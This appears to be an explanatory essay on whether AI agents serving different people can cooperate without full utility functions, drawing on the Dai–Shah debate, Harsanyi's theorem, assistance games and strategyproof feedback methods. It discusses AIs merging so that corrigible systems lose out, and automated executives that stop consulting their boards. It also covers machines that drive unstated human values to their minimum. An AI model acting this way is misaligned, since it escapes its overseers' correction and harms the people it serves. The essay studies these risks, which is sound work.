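# Can AI systems aligned with different people cooperate without their full utility functions?

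## The question and what would count as an answer

If AI systems come to manage a large share of human affairs, each serving a particular person, company or government, they will have to deal with one another over land, money, computing power and much else, and much will depend on how well they can cooperate. The problem belongs partly to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, and partly to the economic theory of bargaining. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, debated it in October 2021 in the comments under a post by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher.

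Armstrong argued in a post that a powerful AI can't be made safe without a good grasp of human values. Every decision such an AI makes trades some effects on the world against others, and only human values determine which effects count as large or dangerous. Shah thought this requirement was too strong. A good personal assistant doesn't know everything their employer cares about, but can do the job by asking when a choice is important and unclear. Shah expected much the same of AI. Cases where a competent AI risked failing because it lacked some piece of human values would probably be rare, minor, or resolvable by deferring to the person.

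Dai replied with five cases that he doubted could be solved so easily. In the fourth, many AIs merge to coordinate better and gain economies of scale. One agent replaces them all and maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher expected number. To join, a person must therefore provide such a function, or whatever else the merger uses. Anyone who cannot stays outside and risks falling behind in later economic or military competition.

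Shah granted that this would be "pretty rough" if the function had to cover whole histories of the universe. He hoped the situation would not arise, because no human could write such a function and AIs aligned with humans would have other ways to cooperate. Dai asked what those ways were, and wanted some reason to think that AIs aligned with different people could cooperate about as efficiently as merging would allow, without a full understanding of human values and without the risk of losing parts of them permanently.

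Shah answered that he did not expect AIs to have clean, explicit utility functions, at least initially. He also considered AIs that work by indirect normativity, meaning that each has instructions for finding out what is good instead of a list of good things. He said two such AIs could agree on how to combine their definitions of the good, for example by giving each person points to spend on influencing particular choices.

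Dai was not satisfied with either part. He objected that parties who are less cautious, or who believe their values fit easily into a utility function, will merge first, and that their advantage may force everyone else to follow. Shah had also said that working out such an agreement would take little effort compared with the complicated plans the AIs would be carrying out. Dai replied that effort was not really the problem, because nobody knows how to coordinate humans without a lot of waste. As examples, he gave administrations that undo their predecessors' policies and lawmakers whose pet projects together leave almost everyone worse off.

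Shah called the first worry plausible, but no more than that. He replied to the second that elections suffer from an alignment problem as well as a coordination problem, because politicians have to aim at re-election, and that faithful AIs would do a lot better. This is a fair reply to some of Dai's examples but a weaker one to the pet projects. A lawmaker who is perfectly faithful to one district still has reason to bring money home to it, and a legislature full of such lawmakers can still waste the budget.

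Dai has since extended the argument. In February 2023, a post on the same forum titled *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* asked whether it made sense to talk about AIs merging utility functions when they increasingly looked unlikely to have any. Dai answered that AIs which improve themselves would probably end up with some stable, explicit representation of their values, because it protects them against drift and manipulation. Even without one, they could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values were a compromise. He added that AIs with simple values, such as one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, would have the advantage either way. Dai's November 2025 list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, still includes the danger that high coordination ability will concentrate resources and power.

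All of this is inference from incentives and could be wrong, but it weakens the first half of Shah's answer. Dai's argument requires only that some parties can combine easily and that people with complicated values can't, not that every AI has a utility function. Shah's answer therefore depends mostly on its second half, the claim that other ways to cooperate exist and are good enough.

### Principals and their preferences

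An AI system's principal is the person or group it acts for. An AI is aligned, in the sense Shah and Dai both had in mind here, when it tries to do what its principal wants. An AI can be perfectly aligned in this sense and still make mistakes out of ignorance, such as selling its principal's old piano without knowing that the principal learned to play on it.

Elicitation means finding out what a principal prefers, by asking, observing or inferring. How hard it is depends on how much one wants to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. That ranking is ordinal information, and any three numbers in the right order represent it equally well. The ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

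Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can compare the strength of these preferences by offering them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and varying the odds until they no longer care which they get. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, which is also the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1). This is cardinal information, meaning that it includes how large the gap between two options is relative to other gaps. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same preferences.

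Because the scale is arbitrary, one person's numbers cannot be compared with another's. Two people can rank the three cities alike and accept the same lottery even if one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. A merged agent that adds up utilities needs weights that set how much each principal's utility counts, and the principals' preferences do not determine those weights.

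Watching people instead of asking them cannot identify their utility functions without some assumption about what human preferences look like. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that the shopper gets more utility from an apple than from an orange, but a function that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence of purchases fits the evidence just as well.

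### Histories of the universe and short lists

Shah's concession to Dai applied to a utility function over whole histories of the universe, which he contrasted with one over a finite set of high-level outcomes. The two are the same kind of mathematical object, but asking a person for one is very different from asking for the other.

The lottery method takes few questions when the list of outcomes is short. After someone ranks *n* outcomes and assigns 0 to the worst and 1 to the best, *n* − 2 lottery questions remain, so the three holidays require only one. The holidays are also familiar and similar to each other, and the person can compare them without considering the rest of the world.

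A history of the universe includes everything that ever happens, so two histories can differ in any respect, with no background held fixed. Even recording just 300 yes-or-no facts about each history allows some 10^90 different ones, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could value each of them separately, so any utility function a person could actually supply has to assume a simple structure. One such structure has each fact add a fixed amount to the total regardless of the other facts. It requires only about 300 numbers, but it misrepresents much of what people care about, such as keeping a promise, which has value only if somebody made the promise.

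Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider and reject listing a person's comparisons directly instead of using a utility function. The list would take up an enormous amount of space and give almost no guidance in unforeseen situations. They argue that people mostly construct preferences from reasons and values when a choice comes up, rather than having them ready in advance. If that is right, many of a person's preferences about the distant future don't exist yet, so no one can elicit them.

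A utility function also requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this requirement as fairly compelling when the options are all alike, such as investment portfolios, but much less so when they range over all kinds of states of affairs. Many of us can't say whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty, yet we wouldn't call the two exactly equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

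Most decision theorists reply that rational preferences need only be extendible, meaning that any gaps in a person's preferences can be filled without contradiction. I think this is correct as a claim about rationality but offers little reassurance to somebody joining a merger.

A person pressed to give a complete utility function can always fill the gaps with something coherent, but the finished function doesn't record which numbers reflect convictions and which are guesses. The merged agent will act on both in the same way.

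The short list does not fully avoid the problem. Someone has to write it, and if a principal cares about something that makes no difference to how the listed outcomes look, the numbers the AI receives as that principal's preferences will not reflect it.

### Ana, Ben and what they have to divide

To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose Ana and Ben must divide a building site, a budget and an archive. They can split each item in any proportion, and half of an item is worth half as much as the whole. Each has told their own AI how much each item is worth to them, on a scale where all three together are worth 100.

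| | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Site | 60 | 20 |
| Budget | 30 | 30 |
| Archive | 10 | 50 |

If Ana and Ben halve everything, each of them gets 50. If Ana instead takes the site and a third of the budget, and Ben takes the archive and the rest of the budget, each of them gets 70 (60 + 10 for Ana, 50 + 20 for Ben).

An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other feasible outcome is better for one party and worse for none. Halving is not efficient, because both parties gain by moving to the second division. The second division is efficient, because any further change that helps one of them hurts the other. Many other divisions are also efficient, such as giving Ana the site and none of the budget, which results in 60 for her and 80 for Ben. Efficiency rules out waste but does not determine who gets how much. A result of 70 each also does not mean that the two are equally pleased,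 for the reason the holiday example illustrated.

The deals each party will accept depend on the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they reach no deal. If a court would halve everything, the disagreement point is 50 each, and neither has reason to accept less. If Ana already held the site and neither could use the budget or the archive, she would have 60 without a deal and Ben would have nothing, so his bargaining position would be much weaker.

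The example also gives a first idea of how much the AIs need to know. They can tell that the second division is efficient from rankings alone (Ana puts the site first and the archive last, and Ben does the reverse). But they need the numbers to find that a one-third share of the budget brings both to 70.

### Two tests

Dai's question contains two demands, and an alternative to merging has to meet both.

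One criterion is efficiency, meaning whether the alternative leaves the principals as well off as a merged agent could have. For Ana and Ben, a method that ends at 50 each falls well short. One that ends at 60 and 80 does not, even though a merged agent with other weights would have divided things differently. Anything lost in reaching the deal also counts, including delay and the time the principals spend answering questions. A small shortfall may be tolerable, because Dai's worry was that those who merge would outcompete those who do not, and the pressure they can exert depends on the size of the gap.

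The other test is whether the alternative protects values that nobody stated. Suppose the archive contains letters from Ana's family, which she never thought to mention, and they make the archive worth 60 to her instead of 10. The deal still gives her 70, but the court's division, which halves everything, would have given her 30 + 15 + 30 = 75. The deal is also no longer efficient. If she gave Ben her third of the budget in return for a fifth of the archive, he would stay at 70 and she would rise to 72. Both AIs calculated correctly, and neither could have detected the mistake from the numbers it had.

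How bad this is depends on what Ben does with the archive. Ana can buy the letters back when she remembers them if he has kept it in good order, but not if he has pulped it. Dai asked about permanent loss, so the second test is whether a principal can still correct an omission after the deal, and at what price.

Either test is easy to pass alone. A merged agent passes the first, at least by the numbers it received, but it would pulp the letters if doing so scored higher on those numbers. Two AIs that refuse every irreversible commitment pass the second, because they will destroy nothing their principals value, but they may leave their principals at 50 each for as long as they refuse.

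## Merging utility functions

Two corporations that want to cooperate can trade with each other or merge. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared the overheads of the two options. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these overheads but raises agency costs, the losses from managers and employees pursuing their own interests at the company's expense.

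Dai thought that two AIs could avoid most transaction and agency costs by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions. They would need to verify only once, during construction, that it does so, and Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. They would then transfer all their information and physical assets to the new AI, which would leave nobody to bargain with, no contract to enforce and no private interests to monitor. If this is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one remained.

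AIs that can rewrite themselves can also cooperate by all adopting the same combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm that each has done so. Dai noted that this process might stop once only two large groups remain, because no third party would be left to confirm a merger between them.

In a 2019 discussion he gave an example of why enforcement matters. Suppose everyone knows that country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each side $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway, which raises B's chance of being conquered to 99%, so B has no reason to agree to the die. Merging solves this because the party that would have broken the agreement no longer exists.

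### Harsanyi's theorem and the choice of weights

The usual argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function can represent them, and that the group's preferences do too. He also assumed that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. (Many later versions assume a stronger condition about what everyone prefers, but *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* confirms that Harsanyi used indifference.) These assumptions imply that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

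Because of the indifference condition, the group's expected utility for a lottery can depend only on its members' expected utilities for it. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility for the coin toss is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and the group's must likewise be halfway between its own. The same goes for any other odds, and only a weighted sum (plus a constant) has this property. Some of the weights could still be negative unless we also assume that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer.

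The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and the outcome depends heavily on them. Suppose Ana's and Ben's AIs merge, using the values Ana and Ben stated for the site, the budget and the archive. For each item, the merged agent multiplies Ana's value by her weight and Ben's value by his, then gives the item to the person with the higher product, so only the ratio of the weights matters.

| Ana's weight divided by Ben's | Ana receives | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
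|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Between 1/3 and 1 | Site | 60 | 80 |
| Between 1 and 5 | Site and budget | 90 | 50 |
| Above 5 | Everything | 100 | 0 |

All four outcomes are Pareto efficient. If the disagreement point is again 50 each, Ana would refuse the first and Ben would refuse the last, but that still leaves a wide range of weights. The division that gives both of them 70 is not in the table and can occur only when the weights are exactly equal. Even then, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the budget, so someone has to tell it to split it one-third to two-thirds.

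Equal weights aren't neutral either, because each person's scale is arbitrary. If Ana doubled all her numbers, equal weights would count her twice as much. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes a long-standing criticism of Harsanyi's result, that nobody can separate the weights from the utilities they multiply. The AIs can agree on a ratio by bargaining, but then merging still depends on bargaining, all of it in one negotiation before anyone hands over anything.

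### A merger that both sides would refuse

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), written two months after Dai proposed mergers, gives cases where perfectly rational AIs would turn down the merger he had described. In one case, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

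A merged AI that adds up the two utilities will pursue whichever goal has the higher chance of success, even if the difference is tiny. Suppose that with pooled resources, making paperclips would succeed 90% of the time and making staples 80%. The merged AI would make paperclips, so the staple AI, foreseeing this, would refuse to merge. Both AIs would accept a fair coin toss between the two goals, which gives them chances of 45% and 40%. But an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two options, so the AI they would both agree to build is not rational by the usual standard. Dai concluded that the standard might be wrong for agents that represent groups.

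Weights of 8 for paperclips and 9 for staples repair the example. Both goals then score 7.2, so the merged AI is indifferent between choosing either one and tossing a coin. This works in general, as *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proved that every Pareto efficient policy for a jointly owned machine maximises some weighted sum, provided that the machine can make a random choice at the start and stick to it. But if the true chance for staples turns out to be 81%, staples score 7.29, which is higher than the coin toss, and the machine will simply choose staples. The parties therefore have to build the toss into the machine's design instead of relying on the weights to produce it. They also can't toss first and merge afterwards, because the loser could back out, just as country A could.

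### Principals who believe different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group and all its members use the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that people often leave this assumption implicit, and that the theorem fails without it.

Dai's September message contains an example of that failure too. Two AIs find a safe, and each is 90% sure of a different combination. A try costs a dollar, which is worth 2 units of utility if spent on something else, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI would try its own guess, since the expected value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. But a merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 45% and an expected value of 1.35, and wouldn't try either. The two AIs, knowing this, would stay separate.

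Critch showed that a merged agent must estimate how well an action serves each principal by using that principal's own beliefs, not an average of everyone's. It must also multiply each principal's original weight by the probability that principal had assigned to everything the agent has observed since, so principals who predicted the observations better gain weight relative to the others. If the principals share all their beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

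In Critch's example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 beforehand, which is better than the 20 they would get by sharing. A robot with fixed weights can't do this. It halves the cake unless one person's weight is more than twice the other's, in which case that person gets the whole cake whatever the colour.

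If the weights can shift and start out equal, then after the robot sees red, Alice's weight is nine times Bob's, so giving her the whole cake scores higher than halving it. The shifts compound, so if Alice were right about three independent observations on which she and Bob disagreed this strongly, the ratio would be 729 to 1.

Alice and Bob both agreed to this, and both expected to gain at the time. But even if Bob described everything he cares about perfectly, he could lose nearly all his influence over a joint agent because he was wrong about the world. Critch also assumed that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs, have already learned what they can from each other, and still disagree, and that the machine has their utility functions from the start. Critch listed learning those functions among the open problems, along with the danger that people will misreport their beliefs and values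 to get a better deal.

### What happens to something nobody mentioned

Suppose Ana often walks along a footpath next to the building site. It is worth 20 to her on the scale she used for the other items, but she never thought to mention it. Ben's stated value for it is 1, since he could store a little gravel there. The merged agent counts the path as worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Ben, so it gives the path to Ben as long as his weight is above zero. If Ana had mentioned the path, she would have got it unless Ben's weight was more than twenty times hers.

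Between two separate owners, this mistake would be easy to fix. Ana could offer Ben a tenth of the budget, which is worth 3 to each of them, in return for the path. She would gain 17 and he would gain 2. In a merger with equal weights, the agent that controls the budget evaluates the swap using the stated numbers. By those numbers, Ana would lose 3 and Ben would gain 2, so the total would fall by 1 and the agent refuses. Ana can explain how much she loves the path, and the agent may well believe her, but it still maximises the function she gave it, as the verification at the start guarantees.

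*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the general case of this problem for one person and one machine. The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete because increasing any of them uses up some of a limited capacity. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

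Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the machine's list ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed capacity to raise something on the list. Ana's footpath is at its lowest value because she has none of it left.

According to the second theorem, the machine will eventually push the person down to or below any given level of welfare, however low, if two conditions hold. First, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than the given level. Second, the floor of some unmentioned attribute is low enough. If the first condition holds for every level of welfare, the result applies to every incomplete objective, so a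 cleverer choice of what to include doesn't help. The first condition is also provably necessary for this guarantee. It holds, for example, when costs and benefits add up across attributes, the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some minimum, and the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as the person gets more of the attribute.

They illustrated this with a system that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but have it optimise only the first two. Total value rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes the system optimises.

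How much someone can lose in a merger depends on the floor condition. Ana can't have less than no footpath, so her loss stops at 20. The theorem is more worrying for things that can get much worse than they are now, such as her health or the safety of her town. It also assumes that every attribute competes for the same capacity. An old tree that was in nobody's way would survive, although a sufficiently capable agent would probably find a use for its wood.

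Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two remedies. The machine can leave every unmentioned attribute as it is, which is safe but requires it to recognise attributes nobody has told it about. Or the person can keep revising the objective, which works if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly relative to how fast the person reacts, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. Dai's merger includes neither remedy. The joint agent could be redesigned to stay uncertain about what its principals value, but then verifying it once would no longer be enough, because each principal would have to worry about how the other will use the revisions.

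### Complete lists with the wrong numbers

Ana might try to protect herself by listing everything she cares about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) answer the objection that the earlier model only considers objectives with missing attributes. In one of their models, the machine cares about every attribute the person cares about and always prefers more of each, but may trade them off at the wrong rate. The machine will then reach an efficient state, where it can't raise one attribute without lowering another. Some objective of this kind leads to each efficient state, so the worst possible result is the efficient state the person likes least.

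Their example is a restaurant run by an AI that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the exchange rate between the two is wrong, the AI serves as many meals as it can and lets satisfaction drop to zero.

Ana and Ben's merged agent is just as sensitive to small errors. If the weights are equal and Ana writes 31 for the budget instead of 30, the whole budget goes to her. This one-point error moves 30 points' worth of goods, so Ben has good reason to suspect that she wrote 31 on purpose.

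Cross and colleagues show that in a world with a limited number of states, none of which the person considers perfect, an objective that is wrong about only one state can still be catastrophic. They imagine an AI that controls two railway switches with four possible combined settings. Its objective matches its operators' for three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. All these results show that bad objectives can pass a given test. They don't show how likely training, or a careful interview with Ana, is to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge.

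Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, derived a lower bound on how much someone like Ana would have to tell a very capable agent for it to be safe, if the agent has a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows with the amount of information required to pick out a safe outcome. The second is large when any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, because the objective must then rank many alternatives correctly. For an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid, they suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the objective might have to rank millions or billions of outcomes.

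That estimate is probably too pessimistic for human values. The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. A second version allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes but none between clusters. People's values have much more structure than either version assumes. Someone who learns that Ana loves her footpath can guess that she would also miss the bench beside it. Even so, the result helps explain why a list of things to avoid is not enough, since each failure is easy to correct once someone has thought of it, but there are too many to think of them all.

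Marklund and colleagues also found that an agent with a poor objective can still do some good if it doesn't pursue that objective too hard. Under a mild condition, any amount of information about the person's values, however small, is enough for some objective and some level of restraint to do better than an agent that knows nothing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise argues for a limit on how hard general-purpose AI optimises, since nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. This remedy is awkward for a merger, because people are supposed to feel pressure to join by seeing how effective merged agents are, and a merged agent that holds back is less effective.

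### Would groups that merge outcompete the rest?

People with complicated values could stay out of a merger if doing so put them at little disadvantage. Dai returned to this in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, arguing that AIs would probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. He added that AIs with a common utility function would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, which undercuts Robin Hanson's hope that those laws would also protect humans.

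He then concluded that a corrigible AI, meaning one its principal can correct or shut down, seems unable to merge with an AI that isn't corrigible or is corrigible in a different way. If Ana can still shut down or change the joint agent, she has power over Ben's share of it. If she can't, she has given up the safeguard that would have let her rescue the footpath. A person who keeps the ability to correct mistakes may therefore be left out of the merger.

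Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether AIs would have utility functions to merge. Even if an AI behaves as if it were maximising something, its neural network might encode that goal in a form that is hard to write down. Ngo also thought that AIs might find coordination harder than humans do. A program that can copy itself anywhere might break agreements more easily than a human, whose body makes it difficult to hide from punishment. And AIs could differ from one another far more than people do, which would make them harder to predict.

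Dai replied that two AIs could merge their utility functions without anyone writing them down. They could isolate the part of each network that encodes the function and have a new agent maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs, although they would probably have to look inside the networks to agree on the weights. If an AI's function is too entangled with the rest of its network to isolate, he expected other AIs with separable functions to be nearly as intelligent and to win by merging. He also argued that designers or evolution will explore many more kinds of mind than biology has, and will favour those that coordinate well.

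The first reply does answer Ngo, but the second assumes that merging confers a large advantage, which was part of the dispute. It also matters how much intelligence AIs would lose if they were built to have a separable utility function, and Dai said only that he saw no reason to expect a large loss.

His other 2019 post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, makes a stronger case because it doesn't depend on utility functions. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what humans can.) Large companies save money by spreading fixed costs, and monopolies that combine can charge each other only what their goods cost to produce. But coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, which limits how large companies can grow. If all the workers are copies of one AI aligned with the chief executive, the costs of conflicting interests almost disappear.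 Dai suggested that a country might put its entire economy under one such AI and outcompete countries that were unwilling to.

An executive can do this without stating any values in advance, because the copies can ask, so the advantage goes to anyone who commands a lot of resources alone, whether or not their values are simple. For Ana and Ben, this is a different danger from the one in the merger. Even if they both have excellent AIs that understand them well, they might lose to a rival who never had to compromise with anybody. That rival's copies would still have to spend effort finding out what the others know and deciding who does what, even though their goals are identical.

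### Critch and Christiano on easily stated goals

Critch and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued about the competitive claim in 2021. Critch imagined two cultures that have advanced AI and want to preserve human values. In one, a group emerges that cares more about efficient business. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of the two cultures agree on rules against it. The first culture becomes more productive, and the second lets a similar group grow to keep up. Eventually the parts of each culture that maximise production cooperate so well that they overwhelm the cultures they came from. Critch feared that if humans are not good enough at bargaining, goals that are easy to express, such as gaining power, will replace values that are hard to express.

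Christiano asked why the business-minded group would win. People who care about human flourishing can also invest most of their money, and need to spend only a small part of it to give everyone alive a rapidly improving life. Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans is tiny, but thought small early advantages could still add up because each would be too slight to prompt regulation.

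Christiano then questioned the cooperation in Critch's story. If the United States and China each have a widget industry, the story seemed to require the two industries to work together better than the two countries do, for instance by sharing what they know about making widgets. But an American firm that gives its knowledge to Chinese competitors will do worse than one that sells it. Competition would weed out the firms that give it away, and selling the knowledge also serves the United States. Dai's economies of scale come from agents who want the same thing, while these firms each want their own profit and face the same bargaining problem as everyone else.

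Christiano had asked for a form of cooperation that only production maximisers could use. Critch answered that highly automated firms would negotiate faster and more creatively, and that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained from it. This is true, but a mutual price cut doesn't meet Christiano's request. Its terms are prices, so firms that served people with rich and complicated values could agree to it too.

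Speed is a more plausible source of advantage. In Critch's scenario, boards let their automated chief executives act so quickly that they rarely consult the board. Each board regrets many of the resulting tradeoffs, but a firm that paused to consult would fall behind the firms that didn't. This would happen even if nobody merged or had simple values, as long as asking people what they want takes time and some competitors are willing to stop asking.

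## A joint agent that keeps learning from both principals

The merged agent gave away Ana's footpath because it was maximising a fixed utility function. Ana and Ben could instead agree on a procedure for finding out what each of them values, and on how to combine the results. Ana's procedure might be to ask her and give her a month to think, and Ben's might be to watch how he spends his own money. The joint agent would then maximise a weighted sum of what the procedures find, updating it as it learns more. Shah had this kind of indirect normativity in mind in his reply to Dai. With this approach, nobody has to write a utility function over histories of the universe.

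*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the version with one person to telling an AI to maximise whatever is written in a sealed envelope, which it may not open. The AI has to guess the contents from what its owner does. With two owners, there are two envelopes and a contract about how to add up their contents. Ana and Ben can still check before signing that the agent follows the contract, but they can't check what is in the envelopes, and neither of them fully knows what is in their own.

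### Assistance games with more than one person

The formal model of this arrangement is the assistance game, in which an agent acts for a person without knowing that person's payoffs at first. With one person the game is fully cooperative, because both do better if the agent learns those payoffs. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people with different payoffs. The agent watches each person do a task, observing their choices but not how much they gain from them. It then acts for everyone, maximising some combination of the payoffs it has inferred, such as their sum. Its designers choose how to combine the payoffs in advance, and so decide how much each person counts.

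People now have a reason to mislead the agent, because it pursues the total while each of them cares about their own part of it. Suppose Ana wants the joint agent to spend 20% of its time on the archive, and Ben wants 60%. An agent that imitates the average of what they show it will spend 40% if both are honest. If Ana is honest but Ben works only on the archive, the average rises to the 60% he wants.

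Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in the December version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, proved that a person can quickly compute the best exaggeration against a standard learning method that works much like this, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent people from exaggerating. But they also found that, in a small simulated world, honesty was best for one person when the other valued something both liked, though not when the other cared only about something the first was indifferent to.

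Combining the demonstrations more cleverly can't solve this in general. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that any rule under which nobody can ever gain by misrepresenting themselves must be a lottery over two unappealing kinds of rule, those that allow only two possible outcomes and those that let a single person choose.

### Making exaggeration expensive

Gibbard's theorem assumes that making a report doesn't directly affect a person's payoff. Fickinger and colleagues get around it by having people receive the rewards from their own demonstrations. Each person's payoff is β times the reward from their demonstration, plus the reward from the agent's later action. Suppose all rewards are whole numbers no larger than M. In a single choice, a dishonest demonstration lowers a person's payoff by at least β and can't gain them more than M, so nobody lies if β is greater than M. If rewards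 needn't be whole numbers, β has to exceed M divided by the smallest gap between someone's best option and a worse one. This gap can be tiny when someone is nearly indifferent between two options, so β may have to be very large.

A smaller β still helps. In a plurality vote among three people over three options, with ties broken at random, suppose one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two votes are split between her second and third choices, voting honestly creates a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to her on average. Voting for her second choice gets her 0.4, so she lies. If voting for an option also means doing it herself once (β = 1), she gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by voting honestly and only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by lying. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that the share of possible preferences with which a voter can gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

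As a real-world example, they cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that in 2016 was taught by pranksters within a day to make racist remarks, and argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences.

This remedy suits a joint agent that does a modest job alongside its principals, but it suits a permanent merger badly, because β measures how much people's own actions matter to them compared with everything the agent will do later. In one of the simulations, β had to be above 100 before the strategic person became honest. Fickinger and colleagues note that demonstrations matter less the more often the agent acts, and a merged agent would hold all of Ana's and Ben's resources and act on them for years. Either of them would lose little by misrepresenting their preferences during an afternoon of archive work, compared with what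 they could gain by tilting the agent's later actions in their favor.

Honest demonstrations can also reveal too little. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. An agent that sees only their favourites won't find this compromise, even with more demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people choose repeatedly but granting each option only the first time someone picks it, so that they work down their own rankings. With M options, the best possible total is then at most a constant times √(M log M) times the expected total. For 100 options, √(M log M) is about 21, whereas picking an option at random can fall short by a factor of 100.

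Later work studies the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on people's comparisons between answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one strategic rater can almost completely ruin the result of an existing method by overstating a preference about something that nobody cares about. They also proved that with *k* raters, any method under which no rater can gain by lying achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case, which is half for Ana and Ben.

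Their own method doesn't fully remove the incentive to lie. It takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences for each feature. Under some assumptions, including that the agent can set each feature independently, raters gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible as the number of raters and the amount of data increase. But the median of two numbers is usually defined as their average, which either person can shift in their own favour, so the method doesn't help a joint agent with only two principals.

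*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) identifies two kinds of rule that do keep people honest. One is to vote on each decision separately and ignore how strongly anyone feels. The other is to pick a person at random and do what they want. Ana and Ben each want the site, the budget and the archive, so every vote would tie. Settling the ties by coin toss would give each of them 50 on average, and so would picking one of them at random to take everything. They could have had 70 each, so in their case using either rule to keep them honest would lose the whole gain from cooperating.

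Even when both principals are honest, the agent has to keep their answers separate. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that a simple reward model, fitted as well as possible to everyone's pooled comparisons, can score one option above another even when everyone prefers the second. A joint agent avoids this if it models Ana and Ben separately and then adds their scores, because a sum with positive weights always ranks one option above another when both of them prefer it.

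### What the agent does about the footpath

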